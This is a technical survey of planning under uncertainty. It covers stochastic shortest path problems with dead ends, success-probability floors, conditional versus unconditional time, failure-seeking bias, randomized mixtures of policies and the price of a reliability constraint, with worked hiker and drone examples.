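# Reaching a goal as fast as possible under a required probability of success

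## The problem: a goal, a required probability and a clock

Reaching a goal as fast as possible under a required probability of success is a problem of planning under uncertainty. The designer of an agent (a robot, an autopilot, a program) sets a goal and a *success floor*, the lowest probability of reaching the goal that the agent may accept. The agent then has to find the fastest way of acting that meets the floor. Such problems come up in robotics, aviation and spaceflight, and some designs for AI agents with limited goals have the same form.

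The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At every step the world is in some *state*, such as the square of a map on which a robot stands. The agent picks an *action*, and the probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the present state and that action. For example, a robot that tries to move north may get there nine times out of ten and slide east the tenth time. Every action has a *cost*. If the cost is time, it is 1 per step, and the total is the number of steps. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. Since outcomes are random, the same policy can produce a different path on every run, so one can judge it only by how long it takes on average and how often it reaches the goal.

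### Shortest paths with random outcomes

An ordinary shortest path problem asks for the shortest route through a network of roads of fixed length. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991) studied a version in which the traveller chooses, at each junction, among probability distributions over the next junction, and wants to arrive with certainty at the least expected cost. They called it the stochastic shortest path problem. Eaton and Zadeh had first formulated it, under the name "pursuit", as the problem of intercepting a randomly moving target in the least expected time.

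Write $J(s)$ for the least expected cost of getting from state $s$ to the goal. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$J(s)=\min_{a}\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J(s')\Big],\qquad J(\text{goal})=0,$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in state $s$ and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to $s'$. In words, the best cost from here is the cost of the best next action plus the average best cost from wherever that action leads. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that this equation has exactly one solution, that one can find it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side over and over, and that an optimal policy exists which depends on nothing but the current state.

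These results assume that the goal is a state that the agent never leaves and where costs stop. They also assume that at least one policy is *proper*, meaning that it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every starting state. Finally, every improper policy must have an infinite expected cost from at least one state, so that an agent cannot avoid the goal forever at no cost. This last condition holds automatically when each step costs 1, but a proper policy may still not exist, and that is the assumption that fails in practice.

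### Dead ends

A *dead end* is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives the examples of a rover on Mars, a robot in a building with staircases and an aircraft that flies into a storm. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) adds a fleet of firefighting drones in turbulent wind, where any collision is a dead end. *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (De Mari Pereira and de Barros, 2026) notes that agents that learn by trial and error also face dead ends.

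Suppose a policy reaches the goal with probability $q<1$, and its successful runs take $t$ steps on average. A failed run never reaches the goal, so its time is infinite and the policy's expected time is $q\,t+(1-q)\cdot\infty=\infty$. A policy that fails once in a million runs therefore gets the same score as one that nearly always fails. Minimizing expected time still works if the agent can avoid every dead end with certainty, because the infinite scores only rule out policies that risk failure. But if every policy carries some risk, they all score infinity and minimizing expected time gives no way to choose between them.

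If the count stops at failure, or steps in a dead end count as zero, the sums are finite but can mislead. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example with two policies. One reaches the goal 95% of the time at an expected cost of 1.1. The other reaches it only 5% of the time, but its first action has a cost of −1, in effect a small reward. If staying in the dead end costs 0, minimizing expected cost selects the second policy, with an expected cost of −0.9. If each step there costs 1, every policy's expected cost is infinite. The example does not apply directly to time, because time steps are never negative. But someone still has to make an arbitrary decision about how to count time after a failure, and that decision can change which policy is chosen.

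Discounting is another common fix. It multiplies the cost of each later step by a further factor below 1, which keeps even an endless sum finite. Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, objects that discounting can change which policy is optimal, and that a policy that circles forever may have a lower discounted cost than the best policy that reaches the goal. For example, suppose a direct action reaches the goal at a cost of 150, while a loop costs 1 per round. With a discount factor of 0.99, looping forever costs $1/(1-0.99)=100$, which is less than the cost of the direct action.

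### A price on failure, or success before everything

Kolobov and colleagues proposed two more principled solutions. In one of them, the designer sets a finite penalty for failure, and the agent minimizes expected cost including that penalty. For example, a business jet would almost certainly get someone to a concert in another city on time, while a cheap flight with a layover might not. Since missing the concert costs no more than the ticket, the cheap flight is the sensible choice. This method is easy to compute, but it controls reliability only indirectly. In another example from the same paper, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of 4 for failure, the risky action has an expected cost of $1+0.5\times4=3$, the same as the safe one, even though it succeeds only half as often.

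When no finite penalty for failure seems right, Kolobov and colleagues propose finding the policies with the highest attainable probability of reaching the goal, then choosing the one with the lowest average cost over the runs that reach it. Teichteil-Königsbuch arrived at the same ordering in the same year. The Kolobov paper's motivating example is an ascent of Everest, where climbers may place infinite value on their own lives. The example is weaker than it looks, because the criterion maximizes the probability of reaching the summit and so treats turning back and dying as equal failures.

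The more damaging objection is that, under this ordering, no saving of time, however large, can make up for any loss of success probability, however small. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proves that for any gain in probability, however small, and any delay, however long, there is a planning problem in which the success-first rule accepts that delay for that gain. In the paper's example, a person wants to cross a river with a waterfall downstream. A perfectly safe bridge stands 10,000 metres up the bank. Swimming is quicker, but at each stroke there is a 20% chance that the current carries the swimmer one square towards the fall instead of one square across. The success-first rule always sends the person to the bridge, even when the river is five squares wide and a swimmer starting twenty squares above the fall would be swept over it less than once in a billion attempts.

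The success-first rule works the same way even when no policy is certain to succeed. Freire and Delgado compare a policy that succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The first policy is better under this rule. One percentage point may be worth a thousandfold increase in cost for some goals, but a rule that treats it as worth that much for every goal is not very useful for choosing a policy.

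### The success floor

The remaining option is to let the designer state directly how much reliability is enough, and to minimize time below that requirement:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[T]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P^{\pi}(\text{goal reached})\ \ge\ p.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ is the time it takes and $p$ is the required probability of success. A policy's *slack* is the amount by which its success probability exceeds $p$, and more slack doesn't make a policy better under this formula. The expectation $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[T]$ can average over all runs or only the successful ones, and this choice has large consequences.

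Roche and colleagues point out that the older problems are special cases of the version that counts only successful runs. Setting $p$ to the highest attainable success probability gives the success-first rule, and setting $p=1$ where certainty is attainable gives the ordinary stochastic shortest path problem. If $p$ is higher than any policy can attain, the designer needs a fallback. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its problem definition. From states where the required probability is unattainable, the agent maximizes its chance of success instead of minimizing cost.

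The formula is a case of the constrained stochastic shortest path problem, in which the agent minimizes one expected cost while keeping others under a limit. Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, give the example of minimizing time within a budget of money. A required probability of success can be written as one of these limits because it is the average of a score that is 1 when a run reaches the goal and 0 when it does not. Limits on other averages give weaker guarantees. Geißer, Povéda and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal and Heuristic Approaches for Constrained Flight Planning under Weather Uncertainty*, a collaboration with Airbus, minimize fuel while keeping the expected arrival time inside a window, but many individual flights can still arrive outside it.

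Earlier work set a required probability of success without favouring quick plans over slow ones. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 1994) introduced a method in which the user supplies a number ε and the program looks for a plan that achieves the goal with probability at least 1 − ε. The idea comes from the engineering of risky systems, where people who cannot or will not assign a value to every possible outcome instead specify a maximum failure rate over some period of use. In the paper's running example, a ski trip, the road to the first resort is open with probability 0.9091. A backup plan for a second resort adds less than one percentage point, because the blizzard that closes one road tends to close the other. A user who requires 90% can therefore stop planning after the first road, while one who requires 95% has to consider other options, such as a flight to Switzerland.

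Later planners supplied the missing objective, though often with some cost other than time:

- Hong, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, route aircraft through changing and uncertain surroundings with a guaranteed level of safety.
- Alyassi and Khonji (2023), in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, plan the manoeuvres of self-driving cars under a bound on the risk of collision.
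- Pan and colleagues describe a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting a worker, with at least a set probability, on as little battery as possible.
- *Low-thrust Interplanetary Trajectories with Missed Thrust Events* (2025) treats a spacecraft whose engine may cut out on the way, and minimizes expected cost subject to a required probability of rendezvous.

The spacecraft paper calls this the "natural" formulation but criticizes it, partly because the average includes runs that miss the target, whose cost is of no interest.

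### A ridge and a canyon

Suppose a hiker has to reach a hut on the far side of a mountain with a probability of at least 95%, the success floor. The ridge route takes 20 steps and always succeeds. The canyon route takes 8 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, but otherwise leads to a dead end.

If the clock never stops after a failure, the expected time is 20 steps for the ridge and infinite for the canyon. The success-first rule also picks the ridge, and would still pick it if the ridge took 20 million steps. Under discounting, the choice depends on the discount factor, which has no obvious connection with safety. The canyon wins at 0.99 and the ridge wins at 0.995. A floor on the probability of success states the requirement explicitly. At a floor of 85%, the canyon would qualify with five percentage points of slack. At 95%, the canyon on its own falls short and the ridge has five points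 to spare, but an agent that can randomize between the routes can do better than always taking the ridge. How much better depends on how long a failed trip through the canyon lasts and whether those steps count.

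## What counts as time when some runs fail

A hiker who tosses a coin to choose between the ridge and the canyon meets the 95% floor exactly, because the ridge always succeeds and the canyon succeeds 90% of the time. Such a plan is a *mixture*, a random choice, made once before the run, between two or more fixed policies. Its speed depends on how time is counted after a wrong turn in the canyon.

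### Three averages

Let $T$ be the number of steps until a run ends, at the goal or in failure, and let $q$ be the probability of success. Successful runs take $t_S$ steps on average, and failed runs last $t_F$ steps before the clock stops. *Unconditional time* is the average over all runs:

$$U=\mathbb{E}[T]=q\,t_S+(1-q)\,t_F.$$

The designer can also add a *failure penalty* of $D$ steps to every run that fails:

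$$U_D=U+(1-q)\,D.$$

*Conditional time* is the average over only the runs that reach the goal:

$$C=\mathbb{E}[T\mid\text{success}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[T\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{success}}]}{q}=t_S,$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{success}}$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. Subtracting gives

$$U-C=(1-q)(t_F-t_S),$$

so unconditional time is lower than conditional time exactly when failed runs are shorter than successful ones.

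If a hiker who goes wrong in the canyon gets stuck after 3 steps, the canyon has an unconditional time of $0.9\times8+0.1\times3=7.5$ steps. The coin toss then averages 13.75 steps, compared with 20 for the ridge. If the lost hiker instead wanders for 128 steps before getting stuck, the canyon also averages 20 steps and the coin toss saves no time. The conditional time of the coin toss is 14.3 steps in both cases. This is slightly above 14, the midpoint of 8 and 20, because the slower ridge trips succeed more often and so make up more than half of the successful runs.

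Failures can also come late. In the example from Teichteil-Königsbuch with a 95% success rate, 90% of runs reach the goal at a cost of 1, another 5% reach it at a cost of 2, and the last 5% fail at a cost of 2. The average cost is 1.1 over all runs and 1.05 over the successful ones.

It is not always obvious when a run has failed, because an agent can fail by giving up as well as by crashing. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, stops counting time at the first moment from which the policy in use has no chance of reaching the goal. Under this definition, a hiker who sits down for good on a safe path fails at that moment, even though they could still walk to the hut.

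### The criteria and their names

Several named criteria in the planning literature use these averages. Kolobov and colleagues call their finite-penalty problem fSSPUDE, where "f" stands for finite and the rest for "stochastic shortest path problem with unavoidable dead ends." It uses unconditional time plus a penalty. De Mari Pereira and de Barros apply the finite penalty to agents that learn by trial and error. The infinite-penalty problem, iSSPUDE, is the success-first rule with conditional time as the tie-breaker. Teichteil-Königsbuch's Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path problem, or S3P, has the same ordering but also allows negative costs. When every step costs 1, iSSPUDE and S3P have the same optimal policies.

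Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, kept the priority on success but averaged time over all runs, including those that fail. Their criterion, Min-Cost given Max-Prob (MCMP), minimizes this unconditional average among the policies with the highest success probability.

MCMP and S3P can select different policies. Suppose two policies both succeed 90% of the time, and no policy succeeds more often. Policy A takes 10 steps when it succeeds and 1 step when it fails. Policy B takes 9 steps when it succeeds and 30 when it fails. MCMP selects A because its average time over all runs is 9.1 steps, compared with 11.1 for B. S3P counts only successful runs, so it selects B, which averages 9 steps compared with 10 for A.

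The same choice arises when a minimum probability of success is required. Hong and colleagues limit the probability of entering a bad state and stop counting cost when the agent enters one. Pan and colleagues train agents to minimize discounted cost over all runs. Roche and colleagues minimize conditional cost, and Otsubo solves both versions.

| Criterion | Role of success probability | Runs whose time counts |
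|---|---|---|
| fSSPUDE (Kolobov and colleagues) | Enters only through the penalty $D$ | All |
| iSSPUDE (Kolobov and colleagues) and S3P (Teichteil-Königsbuch) | Maximized first | Successful runs only |
| MCMP (Trevizan and colleagues) | Maximized first | All, up to failure |
| Chance-constrained problem (Hong and colleagues) | Must meet a floor | All, up to failure |
| Safety-constrained conditional-cost problem (Roche and colleagues) | Must meet a floor | Successful runs only |

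### Failure-seeking bias

Roche and colleagues give a small example in which choosing by unconditional time leads to a clearly worse policy. Every action costs 5. A safe first action leads to a path that reaches the goal after three more actions, for a total cost of 20. A risky first action leads with probability 0.4 to a longer path, which reaches the goal after four more actions, for a total cost of 25. With probability 0.6 it leads immediately to a dead end, which ends the run at a cost of 5.

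The risky action fails more often than it succeeds, and it is slower even when it succeeds. But its unconditional cost is

$$0.4\times25+0.6\times5=13,$$

which is less than 20. The early failures are so cheap that they more than make up for the slow successes. Roche and colleagues call this *failure-seeking bias*: the pull toward failing early that arises when a failed run stops the clock cheaply. Conditional cost ranks the two policies correctly, at 20 and 25.

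A failure penalty of $D$ raises the cost of the risky policy to $13+0.6D$. With $D=10$, the cost is 19, so the risky policy is still better. It becomes worse only when $D$ exceeds $7/0.6\approx11.7$.

The same calculation works for any two policies. If policy A is more reliable than policy B but has a higher unconditional time, they tie when

$$D^*=\frac{U_A-U_B}{q_A-q_B}.$$

For the ridge and the canyon with its 3-step failures, the break-even penalty is $12.5/0.1=125$ steps. Any smaller penalty favours the canyon.

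Now suppose the designer sets no penalty but requires a success probability of 0.7. The risky policy no longer qualifies on its own. An even mixture of the safe and risky policies does, since $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.4=0.7$. Its unconditional cost is $0.5\times20+0.5\times13=16.5$, so it beats the safe policy by 3.5. Its successful runs, however, cost more on average than the safe policy's:

$$\frac{0.5\times20+0.5\times0.4\times25}{0.7}\approx21.4.$$

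The agent now fails in 30% of runs and takes longer when it succeeds, yet it gets a better score. A higher floor reduces this effect. At 0.95, the agent can take the risky action in only one run out of twelve, and the average falls only to about 19.4. But the break-even penalty is 11.7 for every floor. The best policy fails as often as the floor allows when the penalty is below 11.7, and never fails when it is above.

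The bias gets worse if the agent can give up immediately at zero cost. It could then take the safe route in 70% of runs and quit at the start of the other 30%, for an unconditional cost of $0.7\times20=14$. This beats the mixture with the risky action, and a penalty must now exceed 20 to prevent this strategy. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) attributes the bias in chance-constrained planners to an artificial action that lets the agent give up at zero cost.

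When the floor is high, the choice between the two averages may matter little. Otsubo simulated a robot that steers past two obstacles to a goal with random steering errors, and ran each policy 100,000 times. The safest policy under each criterion took about 19.3 steps in successful runs, with 9 collisions under the conditional criterion and 12 under the unconditional one. With a floor of 95%, successful runs took about 16.1 steps under either criterion, and each policy collided 3,014 times. This agreement follows from the formula for $U-C$, because with a failure rate of 3%, even failures that took no time would lower the average by only about half a step.

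Otsubo's test also showed an advantage of counting failed runs. When the cost after a collision with the wall rose from 1 to 100, the policy optimized for unconditional cost stopped hitting the wall. Conditional cost leaves out failed runs, so it cannot distinguish low-cost failures from high-cost ones.

### Choosing a failure penalty

Kolobov and colleagues proved that every problem has its own threshold for the penalty $D$, above which the finite-penalty criterion and the success-first rule have the same optimal policies. A large enough penalty therefore removes failure-seeking bias. Below the threshold, a policy that is optimal under the finite-penalty criterion may have an arbitrarily low chance of success. They knew of no principled way to choose $D$, although they found it easy to guess a large enough value for their test problems.

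Freire and Delgado proved that for any fixed penalty $D$, there is a problem in which the penalty favours a less reliable policy. They compared a policy that succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds 89% of the time at a cost of 1. If those costs are averages over all runs, $D$ must exceed $999/0.01=99{,}900$ to favour the more reliable policy.

A very large penalty defeats the purpose of a floor because the penalty, rather than the designer's stated limit, then determines how much risk the agent takes. In one test by Roche and colleagues, a penalty of 100 produced a policy that always succeeded, whatever floor they set. With a penalty of 50, the success probability was about 0.94 even when the floor was 0.15.

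There is also a technical problem with charging $D$ only in dead ends. Kolobov and colleagues describe a state whose only action costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$ and reaches the goal with a small probability $\varepsilon$, but otherwise leads to a dead end. Its expected cost is

$$\varepsilon(D+1)+(1-\varepsilon)D=D+\varepsilon.$$

The expected cost in a state with some chance of reaching the goal can exceed the dead-end cost $D$ by $\varepsilon$, which makes that state look worse than one with no chance. Raising $D$ does not help, because the difference is always $\varepsilon$. The proposed solution is to let the agent give up, at a cost of $D$, in any state where the expected cost of continuing is at least $D$.

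This changes the meaning of the penalty $D$, which becomes the highest average cost the agent will accept to reach the goal. In Roche and colleagues' example, a penalty of 15 charged only in the dead end makes the safe policy best. If the agent can take the same penalty and give up anywhere, it gives up at the start, because even the safe route costs 20. That is reasonable if reaching the goal is worth only 15, but a designer who chose 15 only to discourage the risky action would get an agent that never sets out.

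### Abandoning late runs

Conditional time, the average time of successful runs, avoids failure-seeking bias because it doesn't count the short times of runs that fail quickly. But failures can still lower the average if those runs would otherwise have succeeded slowly.

Suppose an attempt takes one step and succeeds half the time, and the agent can repeat it as often as it likes without danger. An agent that keeps trying succeeds with probability 1 and takes 2 steps on average. If it stops after $k$ failed attempts, its success probability is $1-2^{-k}$ and its conditional time is

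$$C_k=\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{k}n\,2^{-n}}{1-2^{-k}}=2-\frac{k}{2^k-1}.$$

| Attempts before stopping | Success probability | Conditional time | Unconditional time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.57 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 1.73 | 1.875 |
| No limit | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With a floor of 0.75, stopping after two attempts is optimal for conditional time. To see why, take any policy with success probability $q\ge0.75$. At most half of all runs succeed on the first step, so these runs make up at most a fraction $0.5/q$ of the successes. Every other success takes at least two steps. Therefore

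$$C\ \ge\ \frac{0.5}{q}+2\left(1-\frac{0.5}{q}\right)=2-\frac{0.5}{q}\ \ge\ \frac43,$$

and stopping after two attempts attains this bound.

The average time over successful runs falls from 2 to 1.33, but no run reaches the goal sooner. With the same luck, a run that succeeds within two attempts takes as long as it would under the policy that never stops. The average falls only because it leaves out the other quarter of runs, which now end in failure but would have reached the goal after two more steps on average.

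The algorithm that Roche and colleagues use to minimize conditional cost shows where the incentive comes from. At each stage it looks for the policy with the lowest expected score, where a successful run scores its total time minus a constant $\Lambda$ and a failed run scores zero. The value of $\Lambda$ depends on the floor. A run that reaches the goal after more than $\Lambda$ steps has a positive score, which is worse than failing. In the repeated-attempts example, any $\Lambda$ between 2 and 3 makes it optimal to stop after two attempts.

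An agent that follows such a rule has to track the time it has spent, because its policy is *cost-dependent*, meaning that its action depends on that time as well as on the state. Roche and colleagues proved that some problems with a floor and conditional cost have no optimal policy that depends only on the current state. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) found the same need for memory in the related problem of collecting as much reward as possible on the way to a goal. It also gives an example in which the best action in one state depends on the reward in another state that the agent can no longer reach. This can happen because all successful runs are averaged together, and whether a late success raises or lowers the average depends on the other runs.

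The reward version has a more extreme result. The 2017 paper describes a series of policies in which the $n$-th reaches the goal with probability only $1/2^n$ but collects a reward of $n$ when it does. The average reward of successful runs therefore grows without limit as success becomes less likely. When the agent minimizes time instead, the average time of successful runs cannot fall below the length of the shortest possible route. Without a floor on the probability of success, the agent could approach that length by abandoning every run that was not perfectly lucky, whereas a floor limits how many runs it can abandon.

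Unconditional time also rewards giving up here, since stopping after two attempts lowers it from 2 steps to 1.5. A failure penalty above 2 steps prevents this, because the expected time still needed to succeed is 2 steps. The success-first criteria prevent it without a penalty, since they rule out any policy that accepts a lower probability of success.

### Matching the score to the task

Unconditional time plus a penalty suits tasks in which every run uses something valuable, such as fuel or time on a machine that others are waiting to use. In these tasks, an early failure wastes less than a late one. The penalty has to cover the loss from the failure itself, as the ticket price does in the concert example. Without a penalty, unconditional time compares policies fairly only when they are equally reliable, which is how MCMP uses it.

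If a failed run only sends the agent back to the start, the natural quantity is the total time until the first success. Call its average $E$. Each attempt takes $U$ steps on average, and with probability $1-q$ the agent has to begin again, so

$$E=U+(1-q)E,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad E=\frac{U}{q}.$$

This score corrects both faults. In Roche and colleagues' example, the risky policy scores $13/0.4=32.5$ per success and the safe one scores 20. In the example of repeated attempts, $U/q=2$ in every row of the table, so abandoning late runs gains nothing. The formula does not apply to a true dead end, such as the loss of the only rover on Mars.

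Roche and colleagues recommend conditional time for tasks in which the time before a failure has no operational value. If a firefighting drone crashes after 10 seconds, those seconds do nothing to put out the fire. The operator cares about how many drones arrive and how quickly. This is a good reason to leave crashed drones out of the average, but not to turn back a drone that strong winds have slowed down. That drone can still fight the fire, even though its arrival may raise the conditional time. Conditional time is safer to use when the agent cannot choose to fail, or when the required success probability is close to the highest attainable. If late arrivals are worthless, the problem can be stated directly with a deadline.

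Freire and Delgado's own criterion, GUBS, avoids both faults in another way. It gives each run a utility $u(T)$ that falls as time passes but stays between fixed limits, and adds a constant $K$ if the run reaches the goal. If $K$ is larger than the gap between the limits, any successful run, however slow, is better than any failed one. If the clock keeps running forever after a failure, every failed run gets the lowest possible utility, so failing early has no advantage. The agent in the repeated-attempts example would keep trying.

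The disadvantage is that equal delays no longer count equally. With $u(T)=e^{-0.1T}$, the function Freire and Delgado used in their tests, a delay from 10 to 20 steps lowers the utility by about 0.23, while a delay from 100 to 110 steps lowers it by about 0.00003.

$K$ can also enforce a floor. Freire and Delgado proved that a policy with success probability $q'$ can be better than one with a higher probability $q$ only if $q'/q>K/(R+K)$, where $R$ is the distance between the limits of $u$. If the highest attainable success probability is $q_{\max}$ and the floor $p$ is below it, the optimal policy therefore meets the floor whenever

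$$K\ \ge\ \frac{p\,R}{q_{\max}-p}.$$

For a floor of 0.95 with $q_{\max}=1$ and $R=1$, a $K$ of 19 is enough. The paper on formal reachability guarantees by Roche and colleagues also derives a sufficient $K$ for a given floor. But a sufficient $K$ may be higher than necessary, and the policy can then be slower and more reliable than the designer asked for.

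## How an optimizer spends reliability above the floor

If failure carries no penalty, an agent that minimizes time under a success floor usually succeeds only at the required minimum rate, even if a slower policy would succeed every time.

### Why the slack disappears

Suppose policy A succeeds with probability $q_A$, which is above the floor $p$, and takes $U_A$ steps on average. Policy B is faster, at $U_B$ steps, but its success probability $q_B$ is below the floor. The agent can follow B in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs and A in the rest. This mixture succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon)q_A+\varepsilon q_B$, which meets the floor as long as

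$$\varepsilon\le\frac{q_A-p}{q_A-q_B}.$$

Because A has slack, the right-hand side is positive, so the agent can use B in some runs and still meet the floor. Each run that it moves from A to B saves $U_A-U_B$ steps on average, so A alone is not optimal. (If B also meets the floor, the agent can follow B in every run.) An optimal policy can therefore have slack only if no other policy is faster. The same argument works for conditional time, because the conditional time of a mixture lies between those of its two parts.

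In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) study a controller that has to keep a system inside a safe region for a fixed number of steps at the lowest expected cost, subject to a *chance constraint*, a limit on the probability that something bad happens during a run. They suggest first computing the policy with the lowest expected cost without this limit and checking how safe it is. They say that it is most often not safe enough, and that the safest policy has too high an expected cost. The same check always fails for an agent that minimizes unconditional time and can give up at the start. Giving up immediately is the fastest policy because it takes zero steps, but it never succeeds, so it falls short of any floor above zero.

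Experiments mostly agree with the argument. Roche and colleagues planned routes for a car on a triangular grid of roads, where a puncture without a spare tyre is a dead end. As they varied the floor from near 0 to 1, the success probability of their planner's policies stayed close to it. Otsubo's simulated robot is a partial exception, since its success probability was two percentage points above a floor of 95%. This is probably because Otsubo's method replaces the probability of failure with an approximation that can only overstate it, so the planner had to meet a stricter floor.

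Slack can also remain when the agent is not allowed to randomize, as with a hiker who must take the ridge on every trip to meet a floor of 95%. This slack depends on how many policies the agent can choose from. With thousands of them, one usually has a success probability close to the floor.

### The frontier

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its success probability on the horizontal axis and its unconditional time on the vertical axis. A mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between their points. With mixtures allowed, the attainable points fill the *convex hull* of the original ones, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The lower right edge of this shape is the *frontier*, where the optimizer can reduce time only by accepting a lower success probability.

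Suppose that a failed trip through the canyon takes 8 steps, like a successful one. The canyon's unconditional time is then 8 steps, and the ridge's is 20. Suppose also that the hiker can stay at home, and that a third route crosses a glacier in 19 steps with a 97% chance of success.

| Policy | Success probability | Unconditional time | Steps saved per percentage point given up, compared with the ridge |
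|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 100% | 20 | – |
| Glacier | 97% | 19 | 0.33 |
| Canyon | 90% | 8 | 1.2 |
| Stay at home | 0% | 0 | 0.2 |

At a floor of 95%, a hiker who starts from the ridge has five percentage points of success to trade for time. One way to spend them is to stay at home 5% of the time and take the ridge otherwise, which gives an average of $0.95\times20=19$ steps. That saves a single step. Tossing a coin between the ridge and the canyon uses the same five points and gives

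$$0.5\times20+0.5\times8=14\text{ steps},$$

a saving of six. An optimizer does not give up reliability evenly or at random. It gives it up wherever each point buys the most time, which here means the canyon.

An optimal plan never uses the glacier, though this is less obvious because no other single route is both faster and at least as reliable. A hiker who could not randomize would choose it at a floor of 95%. But a hiker who takes the ridge 70% of the time and the canyon 30% of the time also succeeds in 97% of trips, and averages only 16.4 steps, so the glacier lies above the line between those two routes.

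The picture also explains why two policies are enough. The frontier consists of straight segments, or of a curve that such segments approximate. A vertical line drawn at the floor crosses it at one point, and that point lies on a segment between two fixed policies unless it is itself one of them. If the less reliable policy succeeds with probability $q_L$ and the more reliable one with probability $q_R$, the agent should use the more reliable one in a share

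$$\frac{p-q_L}{q_R-q_L}$$

of runs. For the hiker this is $(0.95-0.9)/(1-0.9)=0.5$. Schmid and colleagues proved the result for systems with continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles. According to *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016), a problem with $K$ separate limits of this kind needs a mixture of at most $K+1$ policies. In one of that paper's examples, a planner has a path of length 130.8 and a riskier one of length 98.7. It takes the longer one 17% of the time, which gives an average length of 104.2 and a risk of exactly 2%.

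Mixtures also help when the goal itself is uncertain. *Optimality and Robustness in Path-Planning Under Initial Uncertainty* (Qi, Dhillon and Vladimirsky, 2021) considers a vehicle, such as a Mars rover, that sets out before its operators have chosen its destination. Until they choose, it heads for a waypoint. The planner minimizes the expected time to the target but accepts at most a 25% risk that the remaining trip will exceed a set length. The best plan in the paper's example uses two waypoints, one with a 36% risk of a long trip and one with an 18% risk, and picks the riskier one about 39% of the time. A planner that rejected every waypoint with a risk above 25% would miss this solution. Qi and colleagues add that a planner needs to compute the frontier only once and can then read off the best mixture for any limit on that risk.

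### The price of the floor

Let $F(p)$ be the shortest expected time that the hiker can achieve at floor $p$. Between the canyon and the ridge,

$$F(p)=8+120\,(p-0.9),$$

so $F(0.95)=14$. The slope, 120 steps per unit of probability, is the *price of the floor*: the extra expected time needed per unit of extra success probability. In more practical units, raising the floor by one percentage point costs 1.2 steps.

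One can find the price without drawing the frontier. Remove the floor, and instead give the agent a reward of $\lambda$ steps for each success. For every $\lambda\ge0$, define

$$\varphi(\lambda)=\min_{\pi}\big[U(\pi)-\lambda\,q(\pi)\big]+\lambda p.$$

A policy that meets the floor has $q(\pi)\ge p$, so its score $U(\pi)+\lambda\,(p-q(\pi))$ is no greater than its time $U(\pi)$. This means that $\varphi(\lambda)$ can never exceed the shortest time that the floor allows, and the most informative $\lambda$ is the one that makes $\varphi(\lambda)$ as large as possible. For the hiker at a floor of 95%, leaving out the glacier,

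$$\varphi(\lambda)=\min\{\,0.95\lambda,\;\;8+0.05\lambda,\;\;20-0.05\lambda\,\},$$

where the terms belong to staying at home, the canyon and the ridge. With a reward below 8.9 steps, the hiker does best at home. The canyon is best from there up to a reward of 120, and the ridge beyond that. The largest value of $\varphi$ is 14, at $\lambda=120$. Since the coin toss takes exactly 14 steps, no plan that meets the floor can beat it.

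The best $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, which is the rate at which the best achievable time increases with the required probability of success. At this reward the canyon and the ridge have the same score, so an optimal plan can use both. To find this value, Schmid and colleagues solve the problem for a trial $\lambda$, raise it if the resulting policy is too risky, lower it if the policy is safe enough, and repeat until they have one policy that meets the requirement and one that falls short.

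A reward of $\lambda$ for success has the same effect on the agent's choices as a penalty of $\lambda$ for failure, because the two scores differ only by a constant. The $\lambda$ needed to meet the floor therefore equals the break-even penalty, which is 120 steps when canyon failures last 8 steps and 125 when they last 3. In the 8-step case, adding a failure penalty of $D$ steps lowers the $\lambda$ needed to $120-D$, so the floor has no effect once $D$ exceeds 120.

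The rate at which added reliability requires extra steps usually changes along the frontier. Up to a floor of 90%, the hiker can meet the requirement by mixing the canyon with staying at home, which adds only 8.9 steps per unit of probability. Above 90%, the rate is 120 steps per unit. The rate can never fall as the floor rises, because an optimal plan first uses the sources of reliability that add the fewest steps per unit of probability. At a corner of the frontier, such as a floor of exactly 90%, there is no single rate, and any value between the slopes on the two sides is valid, in this case between 8.9 and 120. If 1.2 extra steps per percentage point is too many, 90% is a natural place for a designer to put the floor.

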